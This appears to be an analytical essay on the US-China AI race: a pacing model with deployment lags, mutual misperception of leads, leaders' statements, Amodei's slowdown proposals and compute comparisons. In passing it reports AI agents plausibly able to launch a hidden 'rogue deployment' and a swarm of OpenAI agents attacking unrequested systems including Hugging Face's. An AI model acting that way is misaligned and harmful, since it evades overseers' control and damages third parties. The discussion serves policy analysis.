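The model's lag of 0.35 cannot be compared directly with the 42 or 105 days of Mythos Preview, because the model's unit of time has no fixed length. All its rates are per unit of time, and different ways of matching them to the real world give very different lengths. With *r* = 3, a firm values profits one unit away at only 5 per cent of profits today. For a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, one unit would be 30 years, and a lag of 0.35 would be more than ten years.

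The growth of profits gives a different answer. With *α* = 2, a firm at full speed multiplies its profits by about 7.4 in one unit if its rival stands still. If a company could do that in a year, one unit would be a year and 0.35 would be about four months. The two answers can't both be right, but this isn't a flaw in the example, whose numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Calculating a real limit in months would require estimates of the hazard, the value of a lead and the speed of safety work, all in the same units, and people disagree widely about the hazard in particular.

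### The assumptions that matter most

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model only two players. METR found internal models worth testing at four American companies alone. Because the danger depends on the most capable deployed model, a third firm that kept racing would expose two pacing firms to a disaster even though those two had given up the profits. An agreement between two leaders would then be worth much less to them.

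The firms also start level, both have been pacing, and each knows exactly where the other stands. Real developers would have to start from estimates of their rivals' progress that can be wrong by months. A firm that wrongly believes its rival is already racing in secret will think there is no pacing left to preserve.

The model assumes that, after the start, each firm sees its rival's past position without error. Real measurements are rough enough that a rival could speed up for a while before anyone was sure of it. Suppose Birch reacts only when Alder's released models are 0.1 units of capability above the expected path. With *g* = 1/2, a racing Alder takes another 0.2 units of time to reach that threshold, so Birch reacts after a delay of *L* + 0.2, where *L* is the deployment lag. At a hazard of 0.8, the limit of 0.35 applies to this total delay, so pacing would survive only if the deployment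 lag were below 0.15. Better tests of released models would therefore help even if companies kept new models internal for just as long.

Of the model's assumptions, a fixed, known lag fits the events of 2026 least well. In the model, if nothing surprising has come out by time *L*, Birch can be certain that Alder was still pacing at time 0. But companies decide when to release their models, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. A period without surprising releases could mean that a rival is pacing, or that it has a strong model it hasn't released.

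This creates a problem for cautious companies. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it was dangerous, and OpenAI slowed Astra for a similar reason. Both decisions were sensible responses to the danger of misuse, but they left rivals less able to see how far the companies had got, which makes pacing harder in the model of the race. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different concern, that society may fail to keep up with a technology it can't see. In April, Anthropic partly avoided this problem by publishing detailed test results for a model it was not releasing, which cut the wait for information from 105 days to 42.

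The model also assumes that an internal system sits idle until its release. But Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 to write code and generate data, and if that speeds up the next model, secret racing builds a larger lead than (1 − *g*) × *L*. Internal use can also be dangerous. Before giving staff Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, although they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This danger makes secret racing less attractive, because the firm takes on risk before it earns anything, while faster research makes it more attractive. Proposition 4 includes neither effect, and together they could lengthen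 or shorten the longest tolerable lag.

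## When both sides believe they are behind

Two developers that hide their best models have to guess each other's position, and both may guess too high. Each can then believe it is behind, even though at most one of them is. This can happen simply because one of them is too cautious about what the other might be hiding.

### Adding up two perceived leads

For the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch from earlier, let L be Alder's true lead in months. Each side's hidden progress, h, is how many months its best internal model is ahead of its best public one, and a is how many months each side allows for the other's hidden progress.

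Alder knows its own internal models but sees only Birch's public ones, which are h_B months behind Birch's best. From where Alder stands, the visible gap is therefore L + h_B, and Alder subtracts its allowance from that. Birch does the same from the other side:

Alder's perceived lead = L + h_B − a_A

Birch's perceived lead = −L + h_A − a_B

Adding the two removes L:

sum of the perceived leads = h_A + h_B − a_A − a_B

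If both sides estimate their own lead correctly, counting a deficit as a negative lead, the two estimates add up to zero, because one side's lead is the other's deficit. A positive sum means that the two sides together overestimate their positions, and a negative sum means that they underestimate them.

The table gives three cases in which L is 4, h_A is 4 and h_B is 2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the American and Chinese positions.

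| Allowances | What Alder believes | What Birch believes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a_A = 0, a_B = 0) | 6 months ahead | Level | 6 |
| Correct (a_A = 2, a_B = 4) | 4 months ahead | 4 months behind | 0 |
| Alder's too large (a_A = 8, a_B = 4) | 2 months behind | 4 months behind | −6 |

In the first row, secrecy alone makes both sides too confident. Both think they are behind only in the last row, where Alder allows for eight months of hidden progress and Birch is hiding two. When both sides think they are behind, both perceived leads are negative, and so is their sum. This can happen only if the two sides' allowances add up to more than the progress they are really hiding, so at least one side must have overcorrected.

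For both sides to believe they are behind, Alder, the leader, has to make a large mistake. Birch can believe it without any error because it really is behind, but Alder has to overestimate Birch's hidden progress by more than its own true lead. If Birch's hidden progress is actually two months, Alder would have to assume more than six months when its lead is four months, and more than 14 months when its lead is a year. Mutual pessimism is therefore most likely between rivals that are nearly level.

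Sound analysis can still lead to an allowance of eight months. Suppose Alder's analysts think Birch could be hiding anywhere from zero to eight months of progress, with every figure equally likely. Their best guess is four months, which puts Alder two months ahead. A manager who plans for the worst will use eight and conclude that Alder is two months behind, even though the analysts' range included the true figure.

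A faulty benchmark can't make both sides more pessimistic if they both trust it. If it overstates the progress of Birch's models by three months, Alder's perceived lead falls by three months, Birch's rises by three, and the sum stays the same. So the disagreement over how to measure Chinese models can't by itself make both countries pessimistic, unless each believes the tests on which its own models look worst.

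A boast, however, can make a rival underestimate its lead. If Birch announces a model that it won't have for another three months, its hidden progress is in effect −3 months. If Alder believes the announcement and makes no allowance for hidden progress, it will think it is one month ahead instead of four. The correct allowance is −3 months, so even an allowance of zero is too high.

### Washington and Moscow, 1957 to 1961

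The missile gap looks much like the last row of the table. Washington wrongly thought it was behind or soon would be, while Moscow knew that the Soviet Union was behind. The American forecast consisted almost entirely of an allowance for Soviet missiles that nobody had found.

Both governments believed they were behind in the missile race, but only the United States was wrong. Whenever two rivals both believe they are behind, one of them is wrong unless they are exactly level, though the one that is behind may still overestimate the gap. The two governments also responded differently. Soviet leaders bluffed and waited for a better missile, while the United States built more missiles. Two countries that both believe they are behind will therefore not necessarily both speed up.

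### What American leaders say

President Trump declared in July 2025 that America was going to win the AI race, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reported. In August 2026, he said that the United States was already leading China "by a lot", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the same claim by June. He says in a clip from the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that China is second and "trailing substantially".

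Bessent has also given some of the most alarming warnings. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China were to pull away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). These are warnings about losing a lead, and a government can fear that only if it thinks it has one. By November, shortly before a trip to China, he was saying that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

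American companies say their lead is shrinking. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, and asked for tighter export controls. Two months later its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger, though Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Someone with that fear would be unlikely to propose slowing down if he thought China was already ahead. The proposal is therefore some evidence that Amodei privately believes China is not ahead, and better evidence than a speech about winning, though a slowdown that bound every developer might also suit one of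 the leaders.

All of these statements are partly public positioning. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings Institution's China centre, says the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its drive for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. His guest R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, thinks that in America the race is mostly a "rationalization of policy" after the fact. Axios wrote in 2025 that the call to beat China came largely from inside the industry. These interests give officials and companies a reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, yet they still say they are ahead, which makes the claim somewhat more believable.

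Officials today may hold a gloomier view in private. In 1960 Eisenhower's officials gave a calmer picture in public than the one in their secret estimates. If intelligence agencies now believe Chinese laboratories have made a large hidden advance, the public might not hear of it.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

The best evidence of private belief comes from China. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke privately to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). It is probably genuine, because two reporters for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily checked it with an institution that had invested in the company (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

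Liang thought China was behind but was vague about how far. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, quotes him giving four figures in quick succession: 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and then, "simply put", two years. Li's English summary, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026), gives a range of 6 to 18 months, which leaves out the two-year figure.

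He blamed nearly all of the gap on a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most had arrived in the previous month or two. He said it would need 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, not counting chips for research. He saw almost no gap in people. He added that Silicon Valley's talk of reaching the limits of ever larger models did not apply to China, which had never had enough chips to get near them.

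Liang was raising money, and a founder who wants money for chips has good reason to say that a lack of chips is the only problem. The two-year figure was also partly a boast. He said that DeepSeek was two years behind with a twentieth of the American computing power, and called this a narrative he wanted to rewrite by cutting the lag to six months or even three. Still, telling investors that competitors are ahead is not an obvious way to win them over, so I trust his admission that DeepSeek was behind more than I trust the numbers.

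Liang gave four figures at once, so he probably was not calculating carefully enough to include an allowance for hidden progress. He may have included one if he really thought the gap was 12 months. In the same month, CAISI found that DeepSeek's latest model matched an American one released about eight months earlier, so a 12-month estimate would leave at least four months for models that American companies had not shown.

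Chinese public statements are more confident. In October, the state newspaper China Daily published Zhang Yaqin's estimate that the gap was two to three months. He put the pre-DeepSeek gap at two to three years. The newspaper also quoted Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a state research academy, as saying that Chinese models were "broadly comparable" with foreign rivals in basic capabilities and could be better in Chinese. Zhang is an academic and Yu has left that post, so neither speaks for the government, whose position has to be inferred from its plans. *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about*, carried by ChinaTechNews in December 2026, describes a Chinese roadmap for becoming the world's AI leader by the end of the decade, which Beijing would not need if it thought it already led.

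| Date | Speaker | Where the speaker's own side stands | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Behind by 6 to 24 months | Private meeting with investors |
| By June 2026 | Scott Bessent, US Treasury | Ahead, with China "trailing substantially" | Public remarks |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Ahead, but by less and less | Call for tighter export controls |
| August 2026 | Donald Trump | Ahead "by a lot" | Public remarks before Xi Jinping's visit |
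| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Behind by 2 to 3 months | State newspaper |
| October 2026 | Yu Xiaohui, formerly of a state academy | About level | Earlier interview, in the same newspaper |

Judging by what they say, the two sides are not both pessimistic today. The Americans think they are ahead, and most of the Chinese speakers agree, but they disagree about how far. Edelman says the American lead is three, six or 18 months depending on whom you ask. If an American believes the lead is 18 months and a Chinese reader accepts Zhang's estimate that China is two months behind, their perceived leads sum to +16 months, which is far too confident. If an American believes the lead is three months and a Chinese founder believes China is 24 months behind, the sum is −21, which is far too gloomy, even though they agree on who is ahead. Because the estimates vary so much, we can't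 tell whether the two countries allow too much or too little for what the other is hiding.

### Behind in chips, behind in energy

Pessimism about one ingredient of AI is much easier to find than pessimism about AI as a whole. The Chinese are openly gloomy about chips. 巨潮WAVE (2026), in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a column on the computing shortage, wrote that Meta had more graphics chips than all Chinese AI companies combined and that Chinese-made chips could do only minor tasks in training. Americans also see the United States as ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one and considered it more important than a few months' lead in research.

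In electricity, by contrast, China is ahead. Edelman says that China has more generating capacity, more slack in its grid and more new supply on the way, while American projects wait a long time for a connection. Liang, on the Chinese side, also told his investors that China had the most electricity. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, expects China to innovate faster in robotics because it makes the components and has the factories to use them in. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who say that China also leads in everyday applications.

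An American who worries about power stations and a Chinese engineer who worries about chips can both be right. The two sides' perceived leads should sum to zero within chips and within electricity, but adding one side's view of chips to the other's view of electricity is meaningless. The mistake is to treat the area where one's own side is weakest as the whole contest. Kennedy did something like this in 1960, when he talked about missiles and said little about the American lead in bombers. Mouton's essay for RAND takes its title from a joke about the same habit in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where a general planning for life after a nuclear war worries that the Soviet Union has better mine shafts. Mouton counts six such gaps in current American thinking about China, including one in cobalt.

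### Pessimism about where the race is going

The trend is the one thing both countries sound pessimistic about. Many Americans expect their lead to shrink, while people in the Chinese industry worry that the chip shortage will leave them further behind. Those two forecasts can't both come true over the same period.

The missile gap was also largely a forecast, so a government that is sure it leads today can still act much as Washington did then. If the United States is six months ahead and China gains half a month every month, the lead will be gone in a year, and someone who believes this will want to hurry now.

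Forecasts of this kind can easily be wrong. A straight line through Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gaps for May and September reaches zero in November, but at the end of that month Ahmed wrote that Chinese models might fall behind. That may also prove wrong, but it shows how quickly expectations about who will gain ground can change, even while people still dispute who is ahead.

### When both sides are too confident

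The opposite error, in the first row of the table, deserves as much attention because it takes no effort. Anyone who compares their own internal models only with a rival's public ones will make it.

Chinese planners may already be underestimating the American lead. Suppose Chinese models are two to three months behind in what the public can see, as Zhang says, and American companies keep models internal for as long as Mythos Preview, 42 to 105 days. If Chinese developers release their models as soon as they are ready, the true American lead is about 3.4 to 6.5 months. A Chinese planner who took the newspaper figure as the whole gap would underestimate it by at least a month. Americans who make no allowance for unreleased Chinese models may likewise be overestimating their own lead.

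Rivals who think they are ahead feel less pressure to cut corners than rivals who fear they are behind. But that belief may not last, because hidden models usually become public. Before January 2025, many Americans seem to have allowed too little for Chinese progress they couldn't see, which would explain why DeepSeek's release that month reminded them of Sputnik. Such a surprise can then lead people to overestimate their rival, as American analysts did after the Soviet build-up of the 1960s.

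With the numbers in the table, Alder at first believes it is six months ahead. Birch then releases everything it has been hiding, and Alder's perceived lead drops to four months, which is its actual lead. If Alder's managers then start assuming that Birch is hiding five months of progress, so that they won't be surprised again, they will conclude that they are a month behind.

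## Decisions about AI that rest on an estimate of the lead

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A country that thinks it is far ahead should feel this pressure less, so the debate that followed was partly about how long the American lead over China is and how much it matters.

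### Amodei's two essays

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second was that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

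He proposed three steps:

- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

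According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks that without a global agreement, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead, take risks that American companies avoid and dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. If these measures worked, they would lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown.

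In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law. One was a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future models. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This time he also estimated the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". That is a little more than most measured gaps, which is to be expected because he knows how good his own company's unreleased models are.

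### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic took two steps on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research would continue during the postponement. The waiting periods would cause a longer delay because they apply again to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI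 by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

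Both sets of figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also assume the waiting period stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. The comparison seems fair if the promise is judged as a way of slowing AI. But the six-week postponement had a different main purpose, and if Anthropic uses it to make its model harder to steal, the estimate of two to three days leaves out most of the benefit.

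Neither step is much evidence of what Anthropic believes about China. OpenAI and Google can carry on, so the American lead hardly changes, and Anthropic mostly loses ground to them. Anthropic had argued earlier that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful slowdown, which are that several leading labs in several countries would have to stop and each would have to be able to check on the others.

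### The same delay with three different leads

The estimate of the gap with China would matter much more if the law required every American developer to wait. The table shows how three possible leads would change under the delays to superintelligence from Gould and Bostock, and under the extra year that Amodei wants for safety work. It assumes that Chinese developers continue at their present speed and that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month.

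| American delay | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 9 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait (1.2 months) | 1.8 ahead | 7.8 ahead | 16.8 ahead |
| 60-day wait (4.1 months) | 1.1 behind | 4.9 ahead | 13.9 ahead |
| An extra year | 9 behind | 3 behind | 6 ahead |

Under Amodei's rule, a government should reject the 60-day wait if it believes its lead is three months, but could accept it if it believes the lead is nine months. A government that believed the lead was three months when it was really nine would reject a precaution it could have taken. One that made the opposite mistake would accept the wait and end up a month behind. In 2026, informed people's estimates differed by more than six months.

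The United States could delay for the extra year and stay ahead only if it has the 18-month lead. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a year's delay would at best leave the two countries level, so he needs either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation to get the time he wants. Lifland thinks even an extra year would be too little. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and to try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, it would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

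The table probably overstates the disadvantage of waiting, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down if those models came later. But it gives every month equal weight, and being one month behind might matter much more than it does today if AI were improving itself quickly.

### Counting chips instead of months

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October, argues that the United States' nine-to-one advantage in computing power is large enough for it to run frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, which Parrack calls pacing.

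One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, if the two labs' models were equally good. By the same rule, if the American lab used only twice its rival's computing power for research, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and would have more than 40 per cent of its computing power left for safety and security. At that speed, a country that fell 1.1 months behind because of a 60-day wait could catch up in about three months.

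Parrack also writes that even with equally good models, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17 times as much left as China for everything else. If four American companies each had to match it separately, the ratio would be 14.

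Going at full speed also has drawbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall. A lead is also of little use if a rival can steal the model, which gives the United States a reason to spend time on security.

Parrack raises three objections to the argument from computing power:

- **China might pool its chips while American companies could not.** If three Chinese developers of equal size combined, the American lab's edge would fall from 3.5 to about 1.2 times, and its speed advantage to about 8 per cent. Parrack is more optimistic, reckoning that each leading American lab could match half of China's computing power with a small fraction of its own. Who is right depends on how widely China's chips are spread among its companies.
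- **Export controls might fail.** This is the most serious problem, because the whole argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio lasting through the slowdown. A government that relied on it would have to keep checking how many chips China was smuggling, renting abroad and making.
- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Parrack's figures suggest that it would still have far more AI to deploy, with several defenders for each Chinese attacker. That is reassuring if the models are about equally good. It is less so if the Chinese model can find security flaws that the American ones can't, however many of them are looking.

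Computing power is easier to estimate than the quality of a hidden model, but it is a measure of capacity, and relying on capacity misled American analysts in the 1950s. Parrack uses capacity more carefully, to work out what the United States could do if it had to catch up. The argument also fits Liang Wenfeng's view that DeepSeek is behind because it has too few chips.

### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

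Within days of the September essay, President Trump cast the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao (*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). European governments said that halting AI was not an option. China showed little sign of slowing down in return. Lin (*China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, 2026) reports that Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy and were set on overtaking the United States. China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and its commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

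These reactions are good evidence that China would not voluntarily follow an American slowdown, especially one that comes with tighter chip controls. They don't show that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down briefly. Trump had said in August that the country was ahead "by a lot". By Amodei's rule, someone who believes that should be more willing to slow down, but Trump wanted to keep the whole lead. Kennedy's government behaved similarly in 1961, when it planned for 1,000 Minuteman missiles despite the low count of Soviet missiles.

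Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. To dominate democracies with AI-driven drones, China would need not only a better model but also minerals, factories, trained units and a way past their defences. Bauschard wants to know which ability China would lead in, whether it would work outside a benchmark and how long the advantage would last. He would worry about a lead in cyberattack that America couldn't defend against, but not about a higher place on a general leaderboard. This is a useful test, though a government that waited for proof of a specific danger might get it too late to respond.

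He also points out that a large American lead could itself be dangerous. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Khrushchev's attempt to restore the nuclear balance by putting missiles in Cuba is a partial precedent.

### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

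Four months before the first essay, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. The lead of 12 to 24 months is a goal, while Anthropic put the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months".

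Amodei's later call to slow down is compatible with this goal, because a lead of that size would allow the extra year he wants. Anthropic also argued in May that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. But the paper mostly describes other uses for the lead, such as setting international rules, winning export markets and deterring China. A government that had worked for years to get ahead for those reasons might not agree to give up 12 months of its lead for safety research.

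Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He questions seven of its assumptions, and mainly disputes how much a lead matters rather than how long it is. Anthropic claims that a regime with a new military capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that countries absorbed them slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters little. The drawbacks of chip controls then matter more, because the controls may push China to build a chip industry that future controls could not affect.

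Ding also accuses Anthropic of strategically invoking a state of emergency. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people to arrive in 2026 or 2027, but by May 2026 the company's estimate was 2028. This delay is a fair reason for suspicion, but a year or two is a small error for a forecast of this kind, and progress since May has been fast.

One reader complained that Ding barely considers recursive self-improvement. Ding does mention it, citing an OpenAI team of three engineers who had AI write all their code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The example shows that organizations need time to adapt, but it is weaker evidence about the AI companies themselves, which have adapted fastest and whose research lead is the one Amodei wants to slow down.

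Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues' model in support. But the sentence he quotes is about the effect of adding teams to a race, not the size of the lead. In that model, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions, which supports Anthropic's position. Ding makes a stronger point about safety when he argues that chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China, so policies that lengthen the lead may make an agreement less likely.

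### Who gains from the race

Stronger chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Stan reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point after the September essay, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be reconciled, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would achieve much, because bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent, can rely on serious government penalties. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) accuses everyone in the debate of manufacturing stories about risk to win the power to define safety.

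The US Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, but it exaggerated its rival's strength, while Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months puts China further behind than most measurements do. An executive who only wanted to frighten Washington would have claimed a shorter lead. A longer lead does help his case for pacing, because pacing would use up some of that lead.

Other companies have interests too, much as the Army and Navy did. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has reason to want fast development and open export markets, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). They might have done so because they were worried, or because a slowdown that bound everyone would protect their position.

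Amodei answers that Anthropic has warned about AI even when doing so drew accusations of hype or of trying to capture its regulators, and that it has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic in the Senate, provides one example. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in China or other restricted regions, which he said no other frontier developer had done. Anthropic must have lost customers as a result, although it also kept out some who might have copied its models.

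The law that Amodei proposed is better evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have followed the law. A company seeking rules to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

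Investors did not seem to think the November measures would cost much. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, but it fits the forecast that the postponed training run would slow AI by only a few days.

Outsiders can check part of what Anthropic says by testing Chinese models, which critics of the Air Force could not do with Soviet missiles in 1960. They have no similar way to check Anthropic's claim that a Chinese lead would be a disaster, so its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt that claim than to doubt its estimate of the gap.

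## What can be observed of a rival's AI programme, and when disclosure helps

American satellites could settle the argument about Soviet ICBMs because every missile needed a launcher, and the launchers were too big to hide. A trained AI model is a file on a computer, and a developer can make a breakthrough without changing anything at its data centre that a satellite could see. Observers can see what goes into an AI programme and what the developer releases, but they have to estimate the rest.

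### What outsiders can count

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that no state could secretly build superintelligence, because satellites would reveal the huge data centres and rivals could also monitor energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. They are probably right that rivals would notice a project of that size, but it would be much harder to tell how well the project was going.

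| What outsiders can observe | What it lets them infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres under construction | The most computing power the owner could soon have | Whether the chips will arrive, and who will use them |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a developer has at least bought | Smuggled or rented chips, and how well the developer uses them |
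| Hiring and publications | Which problems the staff are working on | Whether the work is succeeding |
| Released models | A minimum for what the developer can do | Anything newer that it has kept back |

Algorithms, training results and internal models leave almost no trace outside the company, so observers depend on publications, leaks, spies or the company's own account. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

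A data centre that draws 100 megawatts could be running about 70,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.788 million chip-hours. In principle, this data centre could do that in 40 hours. It could also be used all year to answer customers' questions, and its electricity use might look much the same. American analysts had a similar problem with the floor space of Soviet missile factories.

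Evidence about capacity is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. Liang Wenfeng estimated that DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Those chips would need very roughly 100 megawatts of power, so a company with access to far less is unlikely to be training such a model. But this reasoning works only while strong models need large clusters. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms reduced the number of chips required.

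### What people knew before DeepSeek's release

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, taking nearly $600 billion off the company's value. Much of what alarmed people had been public for weeks:

- On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of R1 and said that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on some difficult mathematics tests.
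- In late December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a long technical report. The report said that the training had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

Few people outside the industry had read the report. Many who heard the $5.6 million figure compared it with the entire budgets of American companies, although the report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Amodei wrote that month that V3 was the release that should have drawn attention, and that Anthropic had noticed it.

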